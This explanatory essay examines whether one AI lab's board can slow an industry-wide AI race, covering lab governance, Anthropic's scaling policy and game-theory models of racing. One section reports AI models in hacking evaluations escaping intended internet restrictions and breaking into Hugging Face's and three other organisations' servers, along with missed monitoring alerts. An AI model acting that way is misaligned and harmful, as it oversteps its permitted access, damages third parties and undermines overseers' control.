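# Limits of single-firm boards in slowing an industry-wide AI race

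## What a board can decide and what the AI race is

A board of directors is the group with final authority over a company. Shareholders usually elect the directors, who appoint a chief executive to run the business. Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, also have boards, but at two of the best known, a body with no shareholders chooses directors. Their founders wanted someone to be able to put safety ahead of profit. Such a board may well control its own lab, but slowing the industry is a different problem because the other labs answer to other boards.

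Directors mostly make occasional, high-level decisions. Fan and Nguyen (2025) write in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that the boards of venture-funded start-ups hire and fire senior managers, approve budgets and pay, and advise on long-term decisions such as selling the company. Directors can also adopt policies that bind the managers, and they can delegate a subject to a committee of directors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) named its two members in October 2026 as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees safety decisions, including model releases. Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require such a committee at every AI start-up.

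Managers make nearly all the other decisions. They choose the experiments, divide computing power between teams, decide when training runs start and judge whether a model is ready for customers. A board can take back any of these decisions, and some boards have explicit powers to stop a model, but directors who meet a few times a year depend on managers for most of what they know. Their strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, is a blunt one. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days.

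All of this authority comes from one company's charter and the law under which that company exists, so it covers only the company and its subsidiaries. Even very close business ties don't extend it to another firm. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the rival lab xAI, $1.25 billion a month over three years for computing power. Anthropic's directors can approve or refuse that spending, but it doesn't let them decide when xAI trains its next model. They can influence competitors only as any outsider can, through persuasion, lobbying and contracts, and contracts between rivals are subject to competition law.

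### Who picks the directors

A public-interest director is a board member chosen to represent the public rather than the shareholders. The term is narrower than "independent director", which under stock exchange rules means a director without close ties to the company. Most of Meta's directors are independent, for example, but Meta's shareholders still elect them.

Public-interest directors can reach a board in three main ways. A government can appoint them. When the US Congress set up the satellite company Comsat in 1962, it reserved three of the fifteen board seats for people named by the president. None of the large AI labs is known to fill a seat this way. A nonprofit parent can also choose the directors, as at OpenAI, or the company can create a trust to choose them, as Anthropic did.

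Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. That legal form doesn't change who picks the directors, so Anthropic added a special class of stock, Class T, and gave it to a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the stock lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors. In late 2023 they elected one of five, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and they were due to reach three of five.

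The same spokesperson said that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the 2026 prospectus doesn't give it that power either. Trustees who want the lab to go slower therefore have to pick directors who agree, and those directors have to instruct the chief executive or find a new one. The directors also have legal duties to shareholders, regardless of who put them on the board.

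The table shows who elects and removes the directors at five labs as of late 2026, except where it gives an earlier date.

| Lab | Who elects and removes the directors | Does one shareholder control the vote? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit parent (terms of October 2025) | No investor does; the nonprofit alone fills the seats |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for a majority of seats, shareholders for the rest | Not for the majority; the founders' joint company controls the vote on the rest |
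| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Shareholders | No single one; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes (2025) |
| Meta | Shareholders | **Yes:** Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | SpaceX, which owns it; shareholders elect SpaceX's own board | **Yes:** Elon Musk, with about 85% of SpaceX's votes |

Meta and SpaceX are both "controlled companies", a stock exchange status for firms in which one person or group has most of the votes for directors. Such firms do not need a majority of independent directors. Dastin, Kerber and Wang (2026), in *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control*, reported that SpaceX had told prospective investors it would have this freedom. SpaceX may still choose to add independent directors, and Meta has kept an independent majority without being required to. Musk is chief executive of SpaceX and chairs its nine-member board (Reuters, *Musk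 and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*). The number of independent directors probably matters little for restraint, because directors who tried to hold xAI back against his wishes could expect to lose their seats. Musk or Zuckerberg could also order a slowdown immediately, without having to persuade a trust or a nonprofit.

Only two of the five labs have a way for public-interest directors to join the board. Even if those directors got everything they wanted, three large competitors would still be free to carry on as before.

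Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 left the trust's majority unchanged but changed the vote on everything else. Anthropic created a single Class F share, owned by a company called Founder LLC, that always carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues later. The seven co-founders have one vote each on how to use it, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does not control it alone, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* points out. The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's personal holding at 1.6% of the total vote after the listing, which would give the seven about 61% together and leave everyone else with about 39%.

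If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the founders' share without payment. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the minority of directors, and the trust would keep electing the majority. So investors who dislike a delay at Anthropic can sell their shares, but they can't vote out the board that ordered it. Shareholder votes are a common explanation for why a board might fail to slow the race. Because that explanation doesn't apply to Anthropic, the company is a fairly clean case for examining the other one, competition from other firms.

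### The race in figures

A "race" here means competition in which each lab moves faster than it would if its rivals moved slower. Fan and Nguyen say the current race began when OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT drew over 100 million users in two months and prompted investors and large technology companies to look for a rival product. Spending has grown since then. SpaceX's capital spending on AI rose from $5.6 billion to $12.7 billion in a year, according to Reuters, and Meta's total capital spending in 2025 was $72 billion.

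Estimates of how many labs are near the frontier differ. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argued in September 2026 that two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up, citing revenue and benchmark scores. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. The two counts are compatible if a handful of labs are a short distance behind the leading two. For whether one firm's board can slow the race, these followers matter nearly as much as the leaders because they could move up.

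The distance between labs does seem to be short. In an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Amodei estimates that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He gave these figures to explain why a six-week delay at Anthropic was "substantial". If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of the gap between US labs and 12% to 23% of the gap to China. These figures come from one chief executive, who had a reason to make six weeks look large but also a reason not to tell new shareholders that their company's lead over its nearest competitor is so small.

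A gap of a few months between labs also represents more progress than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part with the help of AI. At that pace, a lab that pauses for six weeks gives up about as much progress as it would have made in twelve weeks a year before.

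There is no comparably simple figure for how often the lead changes, because different labs can lead on revenue, test scores and unreleased models. The pace of releases gives a rough idea. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dates Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September 2026 and its release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, about seven weeks later. A competitor three months behind a lab releasing at that pace is about two releases behind, so one strong model or one delay might be enough to change which lab is ahead.

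### Four ways to hold back

Restraint here means any choice by a lab to train, deploy or release later or less than it could. The term covers four different things, and a board that orders one has not necessarily ordered the others.

A lab can delay training. Anthropic announced such a delay on 30 November 2026, moving the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January at the earliest. A delay limits capability itself, since an untrained model can't be used or stolen, but it is very hard to check from outside. Tech Trenches, a critic's newsletter, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. The same post concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so some delay probably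 did occur.

Limiting internal use is a newer idea. Labs now use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on greater capability. Work on safety, security and alignment (getting models to act as people intend) is exempt. Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt, which is difficult when the same experiment can serve both exempt and restricted research.

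Delaying release is the kind of slowdown most visible to customers. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. A delayed release keeps a model away from people who might misuse it, but the lab can still use the model internally, so capabilities can keep growing while the public sees a pause.

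The last kind of restraint has no set date. A lab can delay stronger models by moving staff or computing power from building them to making them safe. This is the closest to a board's ordinary work, since boards approve budgets, but it is easy to promise and then neglect. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024.

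If a board can order these things only at its own lab, how much does its restraint slow the race as a whole?

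## The case that competitors cancel out one lab's restraint

On one view, a single lab's restraint does very little to slow the industry. If a lab holds back, its competitors do the work, win the customers or take the lead instead, and the capability its board wanted to postpone arrives at about the same time from someone else. Displacement is the part of a lab's restraint that competitors undo in this way. Some people who hold this view also think restraint can make things worse, because the lab that takes over may be less careful. A 2023 TIME essay described the fear that a pause by a careful lab would leave humanity's future to "a more reckless lab".

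Anthropic was once the lab best known for promising to pause, but it has since made the fullest official argument against pausing alone.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as their capabilities grow. The company pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It would have to pause if capabilities advanced faster than the safeguards. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that has no such general pledge.

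Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which labs acting separately get a worse result than they could by acting together. The total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

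Anthropic also concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", though the company thought it likely enough to prepare for. Displacement was therefore still a forecast in February 2026.

Competitors were only part of the reason. Anthropic (2026) lists three difficulties with the old version in its announcement of the new one. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the case for asking others to act was weak. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to build the safeguards that the most capable models would need. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest security standard "currently not possible". The old pledge could therefore have committed the company to a pause with no foreseeable end, which would outlast any lead over competitors.

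The old pledge also had an escape clause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, trace it back to the first version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the clause so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, makes the same point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but he accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for it. The rewrite mainly changed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors lagged. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

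The new policy still requires a delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or, in the exact words, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
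- **Every competitor at that level is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that they can all make such an argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither situation covers a close race with a less careful competitor, where directors would face the most pressure. Anthropic doesn't define "significant" in weeks or any other unit, and the condition depends on the company's own belief about its lead. If US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei estimates, the first condition may seldom hold for long. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI blogger thezvi objects that the company now commits to safety only when it is in the lead, and could change its mind about that too.

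The rewrite did give directors a new role. Anthropic must now publish regular Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of its models and why it is going ahead anyway. The chief executive and one other officer normally approve them. But if a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks regardless, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report, which must then include an analysis of competitors' models and safeguards. Public-interest directors at Anthropic must therefore decide whether to accept the displacement argument.

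They can also order a pause that the policy doesn't require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the reasoning about competitors almost word for word. But Anthropic makes clear in its notes on the update that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, even though it gave up an obligation to pause. It used this option in November, when it put off pretraining as a precaution.

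### What people inside the labs wrote

In July 2026, employees of competing labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people signed. They included Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the resulting systems, and wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. In a separate comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

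Fortune (2026) reported that experts think a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race by themselves.

The letter is good evidence of competitive pressure, since several signatories help set the pace at their own labs. It is weaker evidence that one lab's restraint would fail, because the signatories don't claim that a lone slowdown would have no effect, and most of them have never seen one tried for long. An executive who would prefer not to slow down also benefits if everyone believes that slowing down alone is pointless. But the signatories asked for tools that could slow their own employers, which suggests they weren't just looking for an excuse.

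### Where the lost ground goes

Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash. A business that wants a better model can buy one from a competitor if its usual supplier is holding back. How many customers switch probably depends on how far ahead that supplier is. If a competitor sells something nearly as good, most customers can switch easily, but if the supplier is far ahead, they have nothing better to switch to. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's setbacks in launching models had caused "costly delays" (quoted in Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

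The sales a lab loses through restraint can speed up the frontier only indirectly, by giving a competitor revenue that it may or may not spend on training. A lab that delays a release loses sales immediately, while one that delays pretraining keeps selling its current products and loses sales months later, when its next model is late.

Researchers who joined a lab to build the most capable systems in the world may leave if it stops building them, and a competitor that hires them can use their knowledge to move faster than before. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its delay to move dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Some of them may prefer to do their old work at another company. The OpenAI staff who threatened to leave for Microsoft in 2023 were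 supporting a dismissed chief executive, not protesting a slowdown, but they showed that the people who hold most of a lab's knowledge can be ready to move within days.

Restraint can also attract people. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the researchers who care most about safety may not be the ones who would have sped up a competitor. Overall, restraint could either draw researchers to a lab or drive them away.

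**Investors.** A slower lab should be worth less to its shareholders, who might then sell, making it harder for the lab to raise money for its next model. Yet Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced its November delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Fortune). The jump is only weak evidence against a simple version of this argument, because one day's price is a noisy measure for a company whose value had fallen from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion within two weeks of its listing, and because shareholders might react differently to a six-month delay. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion, so it didn't need investors' approval for a while.

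Investors' money matters mainly because it buys computing power. Anthropic, writing about competition between the US and China, calls computing power the most important ingredient for frontier models. Chips that one lab doesn't use can train a competitor's models. If a long pause led Anthropic to rent less capacity from SpaceX, for example, SpaceX could give the spare chips to its own lab, xAI. Anthropic's six-week delay was probably too short for that, particularly since the company kept smaller research projects running.

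Anthropic stresses influence over standards and law more than any other channel. A lab at the frontier can study the most capable models, show that a safeguard works, and speak to governments as a company whose example matters. In its policy, Anthropic predicts that responsible developers would lose much of this ability if they fell behind. Amodei argues that the leading company has more power to pull others towards better practices, but adds that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

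That admission is a problem for the argument, because a lab that needs the lead to be influential has a reason to speed up, which gives the competitors it hopes to influence a reason to speed up too. thezvi makes this objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and adds that a lab can also set an example from second place, a point Amodei partly accepts in a footnote. The claim about influence is also the hardest of these to test. Sales, departures and rented chips can be counted, but it is hard to measure how much less a regulator listens to the second-best lab.

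### Which labs gain

Labs whose directors worry most about the risks are the most likely to hold back, so if restraint means losing ground, the cautious labs lose it. Over several rounds, this selection effect could leave less careful companies at the frontier, even if no company had become less careful.

*We're Not Ready*, a post from the debate over earlier versions of the policy, warns that badly designed regulation that relies on people's honour might lead those more concerned about risk to drop out of AI development while the less concerned race ahead. The warning was about weak rules, but the same mechanism applies when a single lab pauses.

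The strongest form of the argument also depends on who controls each lab. If restraint by Anthropic and OpenAI sends customers and researchers to Meta and xAI, decisions about the most capable models shift from boards that could refuse the chief executive to controlling owners whom no independent board can overrule. That is a serious concern for a director who represents the public. But the argument assumes that these owners would be less careful, which doesn't necessarily follow from their being less accountable. It also assumes that Meta and xAI would gain what the other labs lose, when customers who leave Anthropic may well go to OpenAI instead.

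### The race as a game

Game theorists would call the basic problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. The illustrative numbers below rank each lab's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Lab A's first.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
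|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B slows, Lab A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If Lab B races, those payoffs fall to 2 and 1. Lab A therefore races in both cases, Lab B reasons the same way, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3 by slowing. A better-informed board wouldn't help, since both labs already fully understand the situation. The philosopher Tim Juvshik compares AI to a subway that some passengers ride without paying, because AI's benefits and dangers reach everyone and each developer is tempted to let others make the sacrifices that caution requires.

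The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a lab would rather race against a slower competitor than have both slow down. If its directors fear an accident enough to reverse that preference, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which slowing down makes sense for a lab that expects the other to do it too. Amodei (2026) seems to have in mind the difference between slowing alone and slowing together when he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated strategy would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

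Labs, however, choose how careful to be rather than picking one of two options. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a level of skill and picks a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill minus its precaution. The fastest team builds the first transformative AI, and its level of precaution is the probability that this goes safely. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team wins safely, the payoff falls from 1 to 0 as the team's "enmity" rises from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (another team's safe victory is as bad as a disaster).

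Suppose two teams have skills of 0.8 and 0.5, know this about each other, and have an enmity of 1. If the stronger team picks a precaution of 0.5, its speed is 0.3. The weaker team could then pick 0.1, reach a speed of 0.4 and win. It would do so because it prefers a 10% chance of a safe victory to none. The stronger team can prevent this only by cutting its precaution to 0.3. Its speed is then 0.5, which the weaker team can match only by taking no precaution. A lead of 0.3 therefore allows a precaution of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead would allow twice as much precaution, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

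More teams can raise the risk because they tend to shrink the lead. If each team's skill is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best team leads the runner-up by an average of one third when there are two teams, but only one sixth when there are five. With a smaller lead, the best team can take fewer precautions before a rival overtakes it.

More surprisingly, information about skill can make the race more dangerous. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, cutting precaution is certain to make a team's victory less safe but may not help it win. Once teams learn where they stand, one that is close behind can see exactly how much precaution it must give up to win, and the leader has to respond. The table gives the average chance of disaster under the model's assumptions, with skills between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of real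 risk.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Accurate reports on a competitor's progress could therefore make restraint harder for a board to defend. But this result applies to knowledge of a competitor's skill, not its precautions, and any agreement to hold back together would depend on knowing those precautions. The model also assumes that the teams race once, the winner takes everything, nobody can make a deal, and precaution always slows a team down. Real labs compete over one AI model after another, and some safety work makes a product better and easier to sell.

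### How much delay a lead can buy

One way to measure displacement is to ask when the world first gets a certain capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading lab would reach it 10 weeks before its nearest competitor, and that the leader's actions don't affect the competitor's speed. A pause by the leader then delays the capability by the length of the pause or by 10 weeks, whichever is shorter.

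| Who pauses | Length of pause | Delay to the frontier | Position of the lab afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader, 10 weeks ahead | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 weeks ahead |
| The leader, 10 weeks ahead | 16 weeks | 10 weeks | 6 weeks behind |
| A lab that is not leading | Any | None | Further behind by the length of the pause |

Competitors undo nothing in the first row, 6 of the 16 weeks in the second, and everything in the third. So "competitors cancel out restraint" is too strong as a general claim, even if competitors carry on regardless. It is true of labs that aren't in front, and of the part of a pause that outlasts the lead. A board that wants to delay the frontier therefore needs to know fairly precisely how far ahead its lab is, but outsiders, and perhaps the labs themselves, can only estimate this.

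Each pause also shortens a lab's lead. The lab in the first row has 4 weeks left, so it can't expect the same result from another 6-week pause before the next model unless it pulls further ahead in the meantime. Pausing before every model would soon use up a lead of a few months.

The result holds only if there is a single frontier and the pause is complete. But one lab may lead in coding and another in biology. Anthropic's pause wasn't complete, and Amodei expects that the research it continued will make up for some but not all of the lost time. That would help the company keep its place, but a six-week pause would then delay the frontier by less than six weeks. The calculation also covers only dates, so it leaves out the benefits of a safer model and of what researchers learn during the pause, as well as the loss if a less careful lab gets there first.

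The most important assumption is probably that the competitor's speed is fixed. Suppose the leader is 20 weeks from the new capability and its competitor is 30 weeks away. If the competitor reacts to the pause by working 25% faster, perhaps with newly hired researchers, it arrives in week 24. Both the 6-week pause and the 16-week pause then delay the frontier by only 4 weeks, and in both cases the competitor gets there first. If the competitor instead works 25% slower, because it feels less pressure to catch up or has concerns of its own, it arrives in week 40. The 16-week pause then delays the frontier by 16 weeks, and the leader still gets there first.

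## The case that one lab's restraint still lowers risk

The simplest reason to think that one board's restraint matters is that some of the harm AI can do occurs while a lab is still training and testing a model. If a careful lab avoids an accident at that stage, displacement cannot undo the benefit, because it affects only who reaches a capability and when. The other reasons depend on how much time a leading lab has and on how its competitors react.

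### Accidents inside the lab

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. To measure what they could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have. It had tried to keep them off the internet. They got online anyway, searched other companies' systems for help with the test, and ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The model responsible for most of the intrusion was for internal research only, so delaying its release wouldn't have helped.

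OpenAI had several chances to stop. It admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw models reaching the internet without permission in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but Axios reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The leaders handling the problem didn't know the significance of what the internal team had seen. OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

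Directors who meet a few times a year couldn't have ruled on the June alert in time. But they could have set rules in advance that barred tests with reduced safeguards unless the monitoring was on, and barred a restart after a serious alert until someone had explained it. OpenAI adopted similar rules afterwards. It now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

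OpenAI's directors seem to have had the authority to do this earlier. The OpenAI Foundation says its Safety and Security Committee governs safety and security practices across the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the review of the incident (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026), but by then the breach had already happened.

Most of what outsiders know about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. It asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A company has little reason to invent warnings it ignored, so the ones OpenAI lists are probably real, but there may have been others.

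Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the tests. The two victims that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A board could have required both without losing much time to competitors.

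How much one careful lab reduces the total risk depends on the other labs. Suppose, for illustration, that five labs each have an independent 10% chance of accidentally causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 41%. If one board cuts its lab's risk to zero, the total falls to 34%. The other four labs would cancel out that gain if each let its risk rise from 10% to just over 12%. They might do so if they hurried to win the careful lab's customers, but one lab's safer testing doesn't automatically make the others more dangerous.

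This argument doesn't cover the remaining 34%. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including openly available ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and its directors can't set the rules for testing those models.

### Spending a lead on safety

Safety research takes time, and a lab that is ahead has time to spare. In an essay on "capability restraint", Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses how a lab might use that time. He distinguishes individual restraint, which one actor can manage alone, from collective restraint, in which several actors slow down because of an agreement, a regulator or some other interaction.

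A lab acting alone can "burn a lead" by slowing down while it is far enough ahead not to fall behind, or it can drop out of the race. It might drop out because it refuses to cause a catastrophe itself, even if someone else may cause one anyway, or because it hopes to ease the pressure on the other labs a little. It could still publish safety research for them to use. Carlsmith thinks individual restraint has a real advantage because a cautious actor can do it without anyone building a powerful central authority to make the others comply.

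He also gives a rough estimate of how much a delay must lower risk to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would end both, a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points for each year of delay. On those figures, a six-week delay has to lower the risk by only about 0.01 to 0.1 points. But this calculation is for an ideal slowdown that covers every relevant actor. A leader that slows down alone gets the same benefit only until someone overtakes it.

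Carlsmith finds individual restraint inadequate by itself. A lab that uses its lead to slow down has only as much time as the lead gives it, which may not be much if everyone else is racing. If it drops out, the remaining labs continue to create the risk it wanted to avoid. He still thinks limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference.

Greenblatt (2025) estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* that a leading company acting alone could use a lead of 2 to 9 months for safety work, while the US government could secure 1 to 3 years and strong international cooperation about 10 years. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a similar company plan for a lead of 1 to 12 months, but concedes that the plan doesn't ensure a high degree of safety because the resources are too small. Amodei estimates that US labs are rarely more than a few months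 apart, so a real lead is probably near the bottom of both ranges.

A delay of a few weeks or months can still give a lab time to make specific improvements. UA.News reports that Anthropic, alongside its November delay, has moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computing clusters and dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These steps are useful even if they don't solve the harder problem of getting a very capable model to act as people intend.

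A lab also needs a lead before it can use one to slow down. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* advises a safety-minded developer to scale up its capabilities aggressively until AI is greatly speeding up its research, and only then to consider options such as a long coordinated pause. A lab that follows this advice adds to the race now for a chance to be careful later. If several labs follow it, they shorten the lead each hoped to use. Directors who approve such a plan also have to trust that the company will stop racing when the time comes.

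### If competitors would rather slow down too

In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing even when its competitor has slowed down. Carlsmith doubts that this is always true of AI, because a lab that races alone can still destroy itself along with everyone else. His example involves two countries, but it also applies to labs. In it, you put the chance of extinction at 50% if your side builds superintelligence first, 60% if the competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes.

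To turn this into payoffs, suppose each lab scores a future it leads at 100, one shaped by both labs at 80, one led by its competitor at 50, and extinction at 0. These scores are illustrative. Each payoff is the score multiplied by the chance of survival. If both labs race, each is equally likely to finish first. Both labs see the situation the same way, and each believes it is the safer one. Lab A's payoff is listed first.

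| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 72, 72 | 20, 50 |
| **Lab A races** | 50, 20 | 35, 35 |

If Lab B races, Lab A should race too, since 35 is better than 20. But if Lab B slows, Lab A should also slow, since 72 is better than 50. This is a stag hunt, in which both labs can get stuck racing even though each would rather slow down if it could count on the other to do the same.

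Suppose both labs are racing and Lab A's board delays its next training run in a way that Lab B can check. Lab B gets 50 if it keeps racing and 72 if it slows down, so it slows down. Lab A's board is taking a risk, because Lab A gets only 20 if Lab B keeps racing. But moving first beats the 35 Lab A gets from the race as long as the board thinks Lab B is at least 29% likely to follow. The same move would fail in a prisoner's dilemma, because Lab B would do better by continuing to race.

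More competitors make a first move harder to justify. If four labs all had to follow, and each decided independently, Lab A would need to be about 73% confident that each one would.

The result also depends on what the other directors believe. If Lab B's board thought that racing alone carried less than a 28% chance of extinction, racing would be worth more than 72 to it, and it would carry on. Carlsmith similarly argues that actors who don't believe in the danger at all would race whatever anyone else did, and wouldn't want even a slowdown that covered everyone. He says labs shouldn't assume that the real incentives favour racing, because if each is sure that the others will race, they all will. He doesn't claim that the incentives favour slowing down.

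A first move has to be credible to change anyone's mind, and a real sacrifice is one way to make it credible. Williams and Freund argue that a pause under Anthropic's old policy would have shown that the company took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. They doubt that a report calling the risk unacceptable would do the same if Anthropic released the model anyway. The November delay is a fairly weak signal by that standard, because outsiders can't check it and, as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. UA.News reports that OpenAI's leaders responded within hours, but they did so by proposing limits on superintelligence, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a delay.

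Competitors also have to know about the move. Amodei said that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, partly because it didn't want to start a race (Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*). The delay didn't prevent the race, but it is a weak test of the stag hunt unless OpenAI knew about it and believed that Anthropic would keep waiting.

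### The "race to the top"

Amodei's theory, which he calls a "race to the top", is that a lab can get its competitors to be more careful by making care a business advantage. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and competitors can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

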